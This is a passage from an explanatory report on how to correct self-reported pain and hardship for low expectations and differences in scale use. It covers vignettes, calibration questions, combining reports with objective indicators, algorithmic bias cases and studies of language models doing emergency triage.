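$$r_{iq} = a_i + m_i x_q + \text{random error},$$

where $x_q$ is the answer that an average respondent would give about the same thing. Once researchers have estimated $a_i$ and $m_i$, they can convert any other answer $r$ to the average person's scale by calculating $(r-a_i)/m_i$.

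Suppose the average person rates a light circle at 20 and a dark one at 80, but Asha rates them at 10 and 60. Her stretcher is 50/60, or about 0.83, and her shifter is about −6.7. If she rates her pain at 45, her corrected rating is 62. This is the slider formula for Rosa and Dev, with circles in place of patients.

But Asha may not place the slider very precisely. Her corrected pain would be 68 if she had rated both circles 5 points lower, and 56 if she had rated them 5 points higher. Benjamin and colleagues show that with a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are noisy and biased. They therefore designed their methods to estimate facts about groups, such as average well-being or its relationship with age.

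They found that people differ substantially in both the shifter and the stretcher. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was general, meaning that people who gave high or widely spread ratings on one topic tended to do so on others. When people answered again after about seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation between them in the stretcher persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shifter did. A clinic that calibrated Asha's answers once and reused the result for years could therefore make mistakes, particularly about whether her answers tend to be high or low.

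The differences within groups of the same age, sex or income were large compared with those between groups. Asha's age and district may therefore be poor predictors of her standards, which would be a problem for CHOPIT.

Benjamin and colleagues checked their correction against questions with measurable answers. People reported their height, weight and several other quantities in ordinary units and also rated them on the slider. The two kinds of answer agreed more closely after correction, which is good evidence that the method corrects for some real differences in how people use a slider. But because height isn't a hardship, this result doesn't show that the method corrects for low expectations.

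The correction made little difference to how life satisfaction varied with people's traits, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The reason seems to be where the average answer falls on the scale. Different groups gave similar answers to calibration questions with an average near 70, but diverged on those with an average near 55. AI developers therefore can't assume that scale use hardly affects reports of distress just because it hardly affects research on life satisfaction.

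### Low standards that circles can't reveal

Asha may rate the darkness of circles exactly as Ben does, since her family taught her to work through pain and that need not change how she judges darkness. The clinic would then find a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1, and leave her pain rating unchanged. If she used low numbers for everything, the circles would help, but her low numbers might come from a cautious way of answering surveys rather than from her history of pain.

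Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Correcting fully for how people rate their life satisfaction would require vignettes about life satisfaction, but people may interpret those differently, depending on their empathy or how they fill in missing details. Questions about circles avoid this, but they correct only for rating habits that apply to all topics. Chen's results also support using specific questions, since vignettes about a particular personality trait worked better than general ones.

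The three-fifths figure describes variation in how people answer calibration questions, and none of those questions is about the respondent's own suffering. It therefore doesn't show that circles remove three fifths of the error in Asha's report. If Asha has low standards only for herself, her understatement isn't part of either the three fifths or the remaining two fifths, and it could be larger than both together. The figure may also not generalize well, because the sample was diverse but not representative and included only people who do paid tasks online.

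Two experts on well-being, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, reviewed the work in November 2025 for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and both praised it highly. Kaiser thought that people are more likely to perceive a circle the same way, but more likely to apply their usual standards to a question about well-being, and he doubted that any single question could achieve both. He also wanted a comparison with the older vignette models and evidence from other countries. Prati's main concern was the burden of extra questions, which he suspects is one reason large surveys have not widely adopted vignettes. It is unclear how well the method works with only two or three calibration questions. When the reviews appeared, Benjamin and colleagues were preparing a revised version with data from a large representative American survey.

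A chatbot could ask more calibration questions than most surveys have room for, perhaps a few at each visit. But a patient in pain might reasonably wonder why her clinic is asking about circles, and careless answers would make the correction even noisier.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

The shifter and stretcher describe how one person's scale differs from another's, but they don't show whether a step from 3 to 4 means as much extra suffering as a step from 8 to 9. This matters when a system adds up reports or compares changes in them. Suppose a clinic can either reduce one patient's pain from 9 to 6 or reduce two patients' pain from 4 to 2. Treating the two patients relieves more suffering if all steps are equal (4 points versus 3), but treating the one patient relieves more if each step above 6 represents 1.5 times as much suffering as a lower step (4.5 versus 4).

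Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied how far people depart from equal steps. They measured the departure by

$$C = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta)}{\max \mathrm{SD}(\Delta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the list of step sizes and SD is their standard deviation. $C$ is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. For the clinic's five answers, if the step from "severe" to "extreme" were twice as large as each of the other three, $C$ would be 0.2.

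In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments, most people used scales roughly linearly. Large departures were rare, and departures were only weakly related to people's recorded traits. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. For about 25% of the estimates, a plausible departure from linear scale use could reverse the conclusion about whether something makes people better or worse off. Allowing any departure, however extreme, raised the share to about 60%.

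The most statistically secure results were much more robust, but comparisons of size were not. For example, estimates of how much extra income would make up for unemployment could change substantially if the steps on the scale were plausibly unequal. Ratings are therefore more reliable for deciding *whether* something harms people than for weighing one harm against another. But Kaiser and Lepinteur focused on the spacing of a scale that people share, and even with equal steps, Asha could start at a lower number than Ben.

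Some people also use only a few points on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10 when rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 (Barrington-Leigh, 2024, *The econometrics of happiness*). People with little education are the most likely to do this, probably because they are less comfortable with numbers. Such rounding can put people in the wrong order. Someone who would have answered 8 on the full scale may round up to 10 and appear more satisfied than someone who answers 9.

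When people round their answers on a scale, the results can look like an effect of low expectations. In Canada, Indigenous people had reported surprisingly high life satisfaction for a disadvantaged group. Barrington-Leigh's model, which estimates how people would have answered if they had used the full scale, overturned this result. The same correction increased the estimated benefits of education and income. The correction depends on a model of who rounds and how, so it can't show what any particular person would have said. But it offers an explanation for some high scores that doesn't assume people adapted to their circumstances.

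Rounding can overstate harm as well as hide it, as when a patient reports a pain of 8 as 10 or a pain of 2 as 0. Benjamin and colleagues' linear correction would not fix either error, because rounding doesn't shift or stretch the scale evenly. Their online workers may also be more comfortable with sliders than the people Barrington-Leigh is concerned about. A chatbot that often gets answers of 0, 5 or 10 from the same person could ask for a description in words before correcting the scores.

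### Asking people to rate their past again

People's standards can also change over time, which is part of what health researchers call response shift. Researchers often look for it with the *then-test*. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 6 before an operation and at 5 afterwards. After the operation, researchers also ask her to rate her earlier pain again, and she now says 9. By her new standards, the pain has fallen by 4 points instead of 1. The 3-point difference between her two ratings of the earlier pain suggests that her standards have changed.

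It may instead show that her memory has changed. She may misremember the old pain, or assume that it must have been terrible because she needed an operation. Vignettes avoid this problem because she rates the same characters on both occasions, but they are hard to write. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes one of the first attempts to study response shift this way. The researchers came to doubt that the method was reliable. Detailed vignettes helped patients understand a character in the same way as each other, but could also make it harder for them to identify with the character and apply their own standards.

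The then-test also works only if something has changed since the first rating. If Asha has had the same pain since her teens, the clinic can ask her to rate last year's pain again, but she will judge it by the same standards she used then. Her two ratings will agree, and the clinic will find no response shift. If treatment relieved her pain, she might look back and call it severe, but the clinic has to decide whom to treat before then.

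## How can objective signs of deprivation be combined with what people say?

If Asha has low standards only for her own pain, neither vignettes nor circles will reveal them. The clinic needs evidence that doesn't depend on her ratings, such as a scan of her spine, the time she takes to climb a flight of stairs, or the number of times she wakes at night according to a sleep tracker. Suppose these indicators suggest a harm of 8 for Asha and 4 for Ben. Asha's felt harm is still 7 and Ben's is still 5, so the indicators are 1 point too high for her and 1 point too low for him.

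The clinic also has to turn the applicants' words into numbers. It doesn't know Asha's thresholds, so it interprets both answers by most patients' thresholds, which are also Ben's. On that scale, "moderate" covers 2.5 to 4.5 and "severe" covers 4.5 to 7. The clinic takes the midpoints, so it estimates Asha's harm at 3.5 and Ben's at 5.75.

The reports favour Ben, but the indicators favour Asha. The clinic could combine the reports and indicators using a floor, a flag, a weighted average or a latent-variable model.

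### Floors and flags

A floor guarantees some level of priority to anyone with certain deprivations, whatever they say. Let $r_i$ be the harm that person $i$'s report suggests and $z_i$ the harm that the indicators suggest. With a cut-off $c$ and a floor $F$, the estimate is

$$\hat h_i=\begin{cases}\max(r_i,\,F) & \text{if } z_i \ge c\\ r_i & \text{if } z_i < c.\end{cases}$$

If the cut-off is 7 and the floor is 6, Asha's estimate rises to 6. Ben's stays at 5.75, so she gets the place.

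A floor based on objective indicators can raise an estimate but never lower it. It works well if the indicators rarely give falsely high readings, even if they miss many people. Anyone they miss keeps the estimate from their own report, although people raised by the floor may rank above them. A floor is less useful when many applicants qualify for it. If ten people reach the cut-off and one of them calls their pain extreme, that person ranks first, and reporting thresholds again decide who gets the place.

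Emergency departments already use something similar. Most of those in the United States sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. In the version of the rules in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, an adult moves from level 3 to level 2 if their heart rate is above 100, they take more than 20 breaths a minute, or their blood oxygen is below 92%. But the nurse applies this check only to patients expected to need at least two kinds of resource, such as blood tests and a scan. A patient who plays down her symptoms may seem to need only one, in which case a fast pulse won't move her up to level 2. Severe pain also qualifies a patient for level 2, which helps Ben more than Asha.

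With a flag, the clinic asks a further question whenever

$$z_i - r_i > t,$$

where $t$ is the largest gap it is willing to ignore. If $t$ is 3, Asha's gap of 4.5 prompts a question and Ben's gap of −1.75 does not. The clinic doesn't have to decide in advance whether her report or her scan is wrong. It does have to ask something useful, though. If it asks again how bad the pain is, Asha will say "moderate" again. It could ask what the pain stops her from doing, since concrete questions about chest pain brought out a good deal of pain among poor people in India.

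Flags also produce false alarms. Suppose the errors in reports have a variance (average squared error) of 4 and those in the indicators a variance of 2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap between report and indicators has a variance of 6. It exceeds 3 by chance for about 11% of patients who don't understate their pain. Raising $t$ to 4.5 cuts this to about 3%, but then Asha's gap no longer triggers a question.

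### The weighted average

The clinic could also average the two numbers, giving more weight to the more precise one:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{r_i/\sigma_r^2 + z_i/\sigma_z^2}{1/\sigma_r^2 + 1/\sigma_z^2},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the error variances of reports and indicators. With variances of 4 and 2, the report gets a third of the weight and the indicators get two thirds.

| | Report | Indicators | Weighted average | Felt harm |
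|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 3.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Ben | 5.75 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 |

Asha gets the place, and both estimates are within half a point of the truth. If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighting of the two numbers is more accurate, and the variance of the combined error is about 1.3, lower than that of either source.

But expectation-driven underreporting means that Asha's error does not average out to zero. Her report is 3.5 points too low, and the weighted average reduces that error to a third, about 1.2 points, without removing it. The average comes close to the truth only because her indicators happen to be too high. If the indicators had been correct, at 7, her estimate would have been 5.8.

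The result also depends on how much weight the clinic gives its indicators. Asha stays ahead of Ben only if the indicators get more than 36% of the weight, which requires their error variance to be below about 7.1.

If someone misreads her scan and the indicators suggest 2, her estimate falls to 2.5. She then loses to Ben and is worse off than if the clinic had believed her. A floor or a flag would have left her at 3.5, which could put her ahead of a third applicant at 3.

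Correlated errors are harder to notice. Suppose the clinic doesn't scan anyone and counts visits to a doctor instead. Asha expects little from doctors and has rarely seen one, so her records suggest a harm of only 3. The weighted average is 3.2, and a flag would not catch the mistake because her low expectations have affected both her report and her records, so the two agree.

If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the most accurate weight for the report is

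$$w_r=\frac{\sigma_z^2-\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_z}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2-2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_z}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the report falls from 33% to 18%. If the clinic keeps the old weights, its combined error has a variance of 1.96, barely below the 2 it would get from the indicators alone. Above a correlation of about 0.71, the best weight for the report becomes negative, because a high report is then mainly a sign that the indicators are too high as well. A program that fits its weights to the data could therefore lower a patient's estimate because she reported *more* pain.

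### A model of unseen harm

So far the clinic has had to assume its error variances. With a latent-variable model it can estimate them. The model treats felt harm as an unseen quantity that affects both the report and several indicators. With two indicators, and leaving out constants,

$$r_i = h_i + e_i,\qquad z_{i1}=\lambda_1 h_i+u_{i1},\qquad z_{i2}=\lambda_2 h_i+u_{i2}.$$

Each $\lambda$ measures how strongly an indicator responds to harm, and $e$ and the $u$s are errors. If the errors are unrelated to harm and to each other, the three measures can rise and fall together only because of felt harm. Writing $V$ for the variance of felt harm,

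$$\mathrm{cov}(r,z_1)=\lambda_1V,\qquad \mathrm{cov}(r,z_2)=\lambda_2V,\qquad \mathrm{cov}(z_1,z_2)=\lambda_1\lambda_2V,$$

and therefore

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(r,z_1)\,\mathrm{cov}(r,z_2)}{\mathrm{cov}(z_1,z_2)}.$$

Suppose these covariances are 4, 3 and 2.4 among the clinic's patients. Then $V$ is 5. If the reports have a total variance of 9, the remaining 4 must be error. The clinic has worked out how noisy its patients' reports are without observing anyone's felt harm.

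The model can also estimate how much a group underreports. If patients with a long history of hardship report 2 points less than others with the same estimated harm, the clinic can add 2 points to their reports. Asha's report rises to 5.5 and her weighted average to 7.2. Unlike simple averaging, this corrects for errors that all go in the same direction.

This works only if the indicators reflect felt harm in the same way in every group, an assumption known as *measurement invariance*. The assumption fails for Mina, who has the same condition as Asha but minds it less. Her felt harm is 4, so her report of 3.5 is nearly right, but the model would add 2 points to it. If the indicators instead miss something that especially hurts poor patients, those patients will report more pain than the indicators predict, and the model will count the difference as exaggeration.

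Correlated errors are a problem here too. If both indicators come from medical records, people who avoid doctors will score low on both. Suppose this raises the covariance between the indicators from 2.4 to 4. The estimate of $V$ falls to 3, and the estimated error in the reports rises from 4 to 6. The clinic would then give less weight to what its patients report and more to its records, even though the problem is in the records.

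### Poverty indices, phones and satellites

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) combines ten signs of deprivation. According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, nutrition, child deaths, years of schooling and school attendance each count for 1/6 of the total. Indicators of living standards, such as cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water and electricity, count for 1/18 each. If $d_{ij}$ is 1 when household $i$ is deprived in indicator $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the indicator's weight, the household's members are poor when

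$$\sum_j w_j d_{ij} \ge \tfrac13.$$

A family that cooks on charcoal, shares a latrine and has no electricity scores 3/18, which is below the cut-off of 1/3. If one member is also undernourished, the score reaches 1/3 and everybody in the household counts as poor. An aid agency could use this cut-off as a floor. It would protect people who can't easily complain, such as children, who make up 617 million of the 1.2 billion people who count as poor.

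Most of this information comes from surveys, so it still depends on what people tell an interviewer. But the questions are about facts, such as whether a child goes to school, so even someone who thinks it is normal for children to work can answer them correctly.

The index can also be out of date. The number of poor people rose in 2026 for the first time since the index began in 2010, by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis. UNDP's press release *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) explains that 95 of the 108 countries had no new survey data that year, so the update only adjusted their numbers of poor people for population growth.

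Governments that lack good income records often use *proxy means tests*, which estimate how poor a household is from things an official can check, such as its roof or livestock. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests to decide who gets cash transfers and similar help. It also cites research on people who misreport their circumstances to qualify. A clinic or charity that bases decisions on possessions should expect some people to hide theirs.

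Phone records are a cheaper source. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, linked survey responses from people in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo to records of their calls, texts and other phone use. They trained models on some of the people and tested them on the rest, measuring the predictions by correlation, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

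| What the models predicted | Correlation, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Household assets | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

Phone data therefore predict people's possessions moderately well at best, and their feelings poorly. Mental health was self-reported, so noisy answers may explain some of the weak correlation. The models were also considerably less accurate when Aiken and colleagues looked only at cities or only at the countryside, and the study covers only people with access to a phone.

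With figures like these, the clinic's assumed variance of 2 looks very optimistic. If an indicator equals felt harm plus independent error, its squared correlation with felt harm is

$$\rho^2=\frac{V}{V+\sigma_z^2}.$$

With $V$ at 5, an error variance of 2 requires a correlation of about 0.85. If the clinic instead had phone data that tracked pain as well as such data track assets in Togo, the best result in the table, the error variance would be about 9.4. The indicator would then get only 30% of the weight, and Asha would score 4.8 to Ben's 5.2. At the best figure for mental health, the indicator would get about 4% of the weight, and the scores would depend almost entirely on the reports.

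Satellite images give better estimates, but for places rather than individual people. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, trained a model called Tempov on pairs of images of settlements taken at different times, then adapted it to household surveys. Across Africa, it explained 63% of the variation in wealth between surveyed places, and the researchers used it to map the continent in squares of 6 by 6 kilometres. When trained on full census data, it explained 69% of the *change* in wealth over a decade in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique. With only 5% of the earlier census, it explained about 30% in both countries.

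Asha and Ben could live in the same square and get the same score. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a satellite study of individual households in rural Kenya that identified the poorest 40% with only 62% accuracy. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests whether a map finds the areas that reference data rank as poorest, and distinguishes this from deciding which households should qualify for help.

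Some maps now include error estimates, which help in choosing weights. The model in *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) predicts a range intended to contain a neighbourhood's true wealth 90% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing the width of that range by 3.3 gives the standard deviation, and squaring the result gives the variance.

None of these sources measures pain, fear or humiliation. The MPI would have counted Vasanti, whose abusive marriage Nussbaum describes, as not poor if she had clean water, enough food and children in school. It also gives everyone in a household the same score, so it can't show that one of them suffers more. A biomarker such as blood pressure can reveal disease that a person doesn't know about, as it did in Rajasthan, but it can't show how much the person minds being ill. A person's own account may be the only evidence of harms like these, and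 a system that discounts that account in favour of whatever it can measure will miss them.

### A historical case: spending as a stand-in for need

Between 2013 and 2015, a large American academic hospital used a commercial algorithm to find patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm scored patients using their insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race. Those in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered everyone else in the top 45%.

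In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

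The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons for this gap. Black patients may have had no transport, been unable to leave work or children, distrusted doctors, or not known when to seek care. Doctors may also have treated them differently.

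Spending is an imperfect indicator of need, even though it doesn't depend on how people rate their own suffering. Like Asha's count of doctor's visits, it depends on people asking for care and getting it. A person who expects little from medicine may complain less and also spend less. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed conventional validity checks, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

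In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models, each on a different target, and the choice of target made a large difference to who got help. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The last model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

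Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores.

Even the best of the new targets is less reliable for someone like Asha, because a model that counts recorded illnesses will still miss people no doctor has examined. Such a model would probably work worse where most illness goes undiagnosed, as in the Indian surveys, than among insured patients at an American hospital.

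### A historical case: knee pain that the standard X-ray grade missed

In knee arthritis, the objective indicator was at fault, and patients' reports of pain revealed the problem. Doctors grade the disease from X-rays using the Kellgren and Lawrence Grade, a scale from the 1950s. Black, poorer and less educated Americans tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could have come from something outside the knee, such as stress. *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that poorer patients consequently failed to qualify for knee replacements and more often got risky opioid painkillers.

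Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues tested another explanation. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295, all of whom had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They then measured how much of the difference in pain between groups remained after accounting for the severity of the arthritis.

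The standard grade accounted for only 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results for poorer and less educated patients were similar. Since the network used only the X-rays, some of the extra pain seems to have come from visible knee damage that the grade did not capture. Networks did better when they were trained on a diverse group of patients.

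If a clinic had combined pain reports with the standard grade, any of the four methods could have failed these patients. A floor based on the grade would have missed many of them. A flag triggered only by reports milder than the grade would never have caught them. A weighted average would have lowered their estimates, and a latent-variable model could have classified their reports as exaggerated. A clinic should therefore investigate when reported pain is more severe than the grade suggests, as well as when it is milder.

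The study leaves more than half of the racial difference unexplained. The unexplained part may come from causes that X-rays can't show, causes outside the knee, or differences in how people describe pain. The method also can't detect underreporting if all patients with similar knees understate their pain to the same degree, because the network learns from their reports. A developer who copied the method would need to make sure the network wasn't guessing a patient's background from the image and reproducing how people from that background tend to talk about pain.

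### Can language models weigh the evidence?

A developer might skip the formulas and give a language model all the evidence, including the patient's complaint, her answers and her test results. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models don't weigh such evidence reliably.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between nurses and emergency patients. AI models wrote 425 of these from the anonymised records of real patients, and clinicians wrote another 50. The six models rated urgency on the ESI scale at five points, first after the opening exchange about the main complaint and then as more of the conversation appeared. The paper scored the ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors most and is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 for chance agreement.

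When the models read a complete written record, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse on conversations, and further questions and answers didn't reliably help. Deleting the opening exchange lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.21, but deleting up to half of what followed made almost no difference. In another test, on 50 conversations, the models could wait for more information before choosing a level. The best model scored 0.295, while three experienced clinicians, who tended to wait longer, scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

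When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, both listed more in the most urgent cases, so they had detected the later evidence. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

This is a problem for flags, because the model might not use the answers they prompt. Asha's main complaint would be moderate back pain. The flag could prompt the right question, and she could answer that she hasn't slept through a night in years, but the model might still not change its rating. None of the conversations in these tests was real, though, and newer models may do better. Models scored higher on complete records, so it may help to collect all the answers first and have the model judge them together in one organised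 summary.

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested how information about a patient's circumstances affects a model's triage decisions. He added one sentence to each of 220 emergency visits, drawn from 32 topics such as insurance, housing and social isolation. Each topic had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For insurance, for example, the patient either had comprehensive private cover or had none and put off care because of the cost. GPT-4o mini then gave each visit an ESI level.

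For about three quarters of the topics, the two versions led to significantly different ratings. Some other topics shifted the ratings in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not. The model rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance, and in the hospital's records White patients were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients with equally urgent problems. So a detail that seems neutral can give one group priority over another.

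Zhang tested one small model from 2024, so the size of these shifts may not apply to current ones. Some of his sentences could also be medically relevant, since a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks may really be at greater risk. But the results are a reason not to correct for underreporting by telling a model that a patient has lived in poverty for years. That sentence could raise the model's estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the developer would not have chosen the size of the effect. It is safer to have the model extract facts from the conversation and have ordinary code apply a floor, a flag or a weighted average, because anyone can then check the numbers.

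Some developers ask models to compare applicants two at a time and then assemble a ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied this for emergency patients and for people who need housing. They looked for circles, in which a model puts Asha ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of a third person, and the third person ahead of Asha. Their measure of consistency is

$$\zeta = 1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

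where $T$ is the number of such circles and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. They also checked whether a model gave the same ranking when they ran it again. Of three models, Llama had the fewest circles but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, so a developer would need to check both.

Neither check would help Asha. Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. A model that always took "severe" to mean more harm than "moderate" could score perfectly on both and still put Ben first every time.

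## What would people report if they had better options?

The clinic could also try to estimate Asha's counterfactual report, meaning what she would say about her pain if she had better options, more information or some experience of being well. This would address her low expectations directly, but "counterfactual report" can mean several things.

### Four versions of a better life

Suppose that Asha's back stays exactly as it is, and one other thing about her life changes. Some invented figures show how much her answer could depend on what changes:

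| What changes | Felt harm | "Moderate" starts at | "Severe" starts at | "Extreme" starts at | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | moderate |
| She learns more about pain | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 9 | severe |
| The clinic guarantees her a place | 7 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | moderate |
| She has three months without pain, then relapses | 8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | extreme |
| Ben's parents bring her up | 6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | severe |

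A doctor might tell her that most people her age sleep through the night and that treatment often relieves pain like hers. Her felt harm would stay at 7, but she might stop thinking of broken nights as normal and start using the word "severe" at a lower level of harm. A guaranteed place in treatment might not change her answer, because if she keeps "severe" for pain worse than hers, expecting treatment gives her no reason to use it.

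Experience could have a larger effect. After three months without pain, she would know what she was missing, so she might mind the pain more when it returned and describe it more strongly. A different upbringing is the hardest change to imagine. If Ben's parents had raised her, they might have passed on their standards, but they might also have found her a physiotherapist who taught her to cope, or she might never have had back trouble at all.

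The clinic therefore has to choose a version before it can estimate anything. The relapse is a poor guide to how much Asha suffers today, because it includes the distress of losing a pain-free life, and she isn't going through that loss now. A relapse might also lead Mina, who has the same condition but minds it less, to call her pain extreme, although her felt harm today is only 4. (Whether the clinic may set aside Mina's present view of her own life is a separate question.)

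### What would a fully informed person want?

Philosophers have developed the information version furthest, though they mostly ask what people would want, not how they would describe their situation. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt (1979) proposed testing desires by having a person repeatedly and vividly call the relevant facts to mind, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) distinguished people's manifest preferences, which may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making choices.

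Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) added a step by identifying a person's good with what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want. A fully informed Asha would have no use for a scan, since she would already know what was wrong with her back, but she would want the actual Asha to have one. Philosophers call Railton's view an ideal-adviser theory because the informed self advises the actual one.

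These theories work well when the problem is ignorance. If Asha doesn't seek treatment because she thinks nothing can be done, learning the facts will correct that belief. The theories are less helpful with resignation, which may persist even after she learns the facts. She could know exactly how well the treatment works and still feel that it is for other people. The clinic also needs to know how bad her pain is compared with Ben's. An ideal adviser might tell Asha to accept treatment, but wouldn't give the clinic that rating.

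David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, questions whether the adviser is possible. To compare a life of constant pain with a life free of it, the adviser must know what each is like, and a description may not be enough. But if she lives through both, the first will affect how she experiences the second. After twenty healthy years, she will feel the pain as a loss, unlike someone who has had it since her teens. Sobel considers erasing the adviser's memory between lives and restoring all of it at the end. She would then have to weigh all those memories at once, and it isn't clear that any one person could fully appreciate what every life was like from a single point of view.

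This objection is strongest against comparisons of whole lives. A clinic only needs to compare bad back pain with relief from it, and many people have experienced both and can usefully describe the difference. These people may still differ from Asha in what they were used to before the pain began.

### Learning from people whose options improved

Researchers can't observe Asha's counterfactual report, but they could look at people like her who gained better options. They could compare these people with others who gained nothing, or compare their answers before and after the change. The difficulty is that better options usually improve the condition as well. With reports again equal to felt harm minus understatement, the change in a person's report is

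$$\Delta r = \Delta h - \Delta s.$$

Suppose a patient understates her felt harm by 2 points before treatment. Treatment reduces the harm from 7 to 4, and she also stops understating it, so her report falls from 5 to 4. Someone who looks only at the reports will think the treatment reduced her harm by 1 point instead of 3, and will not notice that she used to understate it.

To separate the two changes, researchers need people whose expectations have changed but whose condition has not. This is fairly easy in the information version. A chatbot could give a random half of its users some facts about pain before asking them to rate their own, and give the other half the same facts afterwards. The difference between the two halves' average ratings would be the effect of the information. For the options version, researchers could question patients who have just secured a place in treatment but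 have not yet started it. The experience version is harder, because people who have recovered must rate their old pain from memory, as in the then-test.

A comparison group is important because people change their answers even when nothing has happened to them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people who took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and some pairs were repeated. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some also seemed to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time. These were judgements about other people, not reports of pain, but they are a reason not to assume that a person's later answer is more considered.

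The clinic could also offer Asha a real choice, such as treatment or $2,000. If she takes the treatment, her choice is evidence that she minds the pain, whatever word she uses for it. If she takes the money, the clinic learns less. She may be behind on the rent, or she may expect the treatment to fail because nothing has ever worked for her.

Whichever method researchers use, they will usually study one group and want to apply the result to another. Let $\delta(x)$ be the average amount by which reported harm rises among the people studied who have traits $x$, when their expectations improve and their condition stays the same. The estimated counterfactual report for the other group, called the target group, is

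$$\bar r^{\,*}_{\text{target}} = \bar r_{\text{target}} + \sum_x \delta(x)\,P_{\text{target}}(x),$$

where $P_{\text{target}}(x)$ is the share of the target group with those traits. Suppose reports rise by 0.5 points among people who have been in pain for a short time and by 2 points among those who have been in pain for decades. If 80% of the people studied belong to the short-term group, the average rise in the study is 0.8. But if 70% of the patients in Asha's district have been in pain for decades, the correction there should be 1.55, almost twice as large.

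The formula assumes that people with the same recorded traits would respond in the same way in both groups:

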